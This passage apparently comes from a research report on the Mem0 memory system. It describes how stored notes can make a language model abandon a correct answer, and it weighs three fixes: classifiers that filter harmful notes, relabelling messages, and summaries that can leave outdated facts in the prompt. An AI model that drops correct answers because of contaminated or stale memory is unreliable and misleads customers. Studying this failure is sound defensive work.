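Filtering out harmful notes looks harder. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict from the question and the notes when a model would abandon a right answer, and most did only moderately better than guessing. Relabelling the messages is easier to adopt because it leaves the rest of Mem0 unchanged, but it could lead the system to record the assistant's views as the customer's. The summary method cannot reconcile an old summary with new information. If the shop later extended its returns period, a stored "30 days" could remain in the prompt alongside the new policy.
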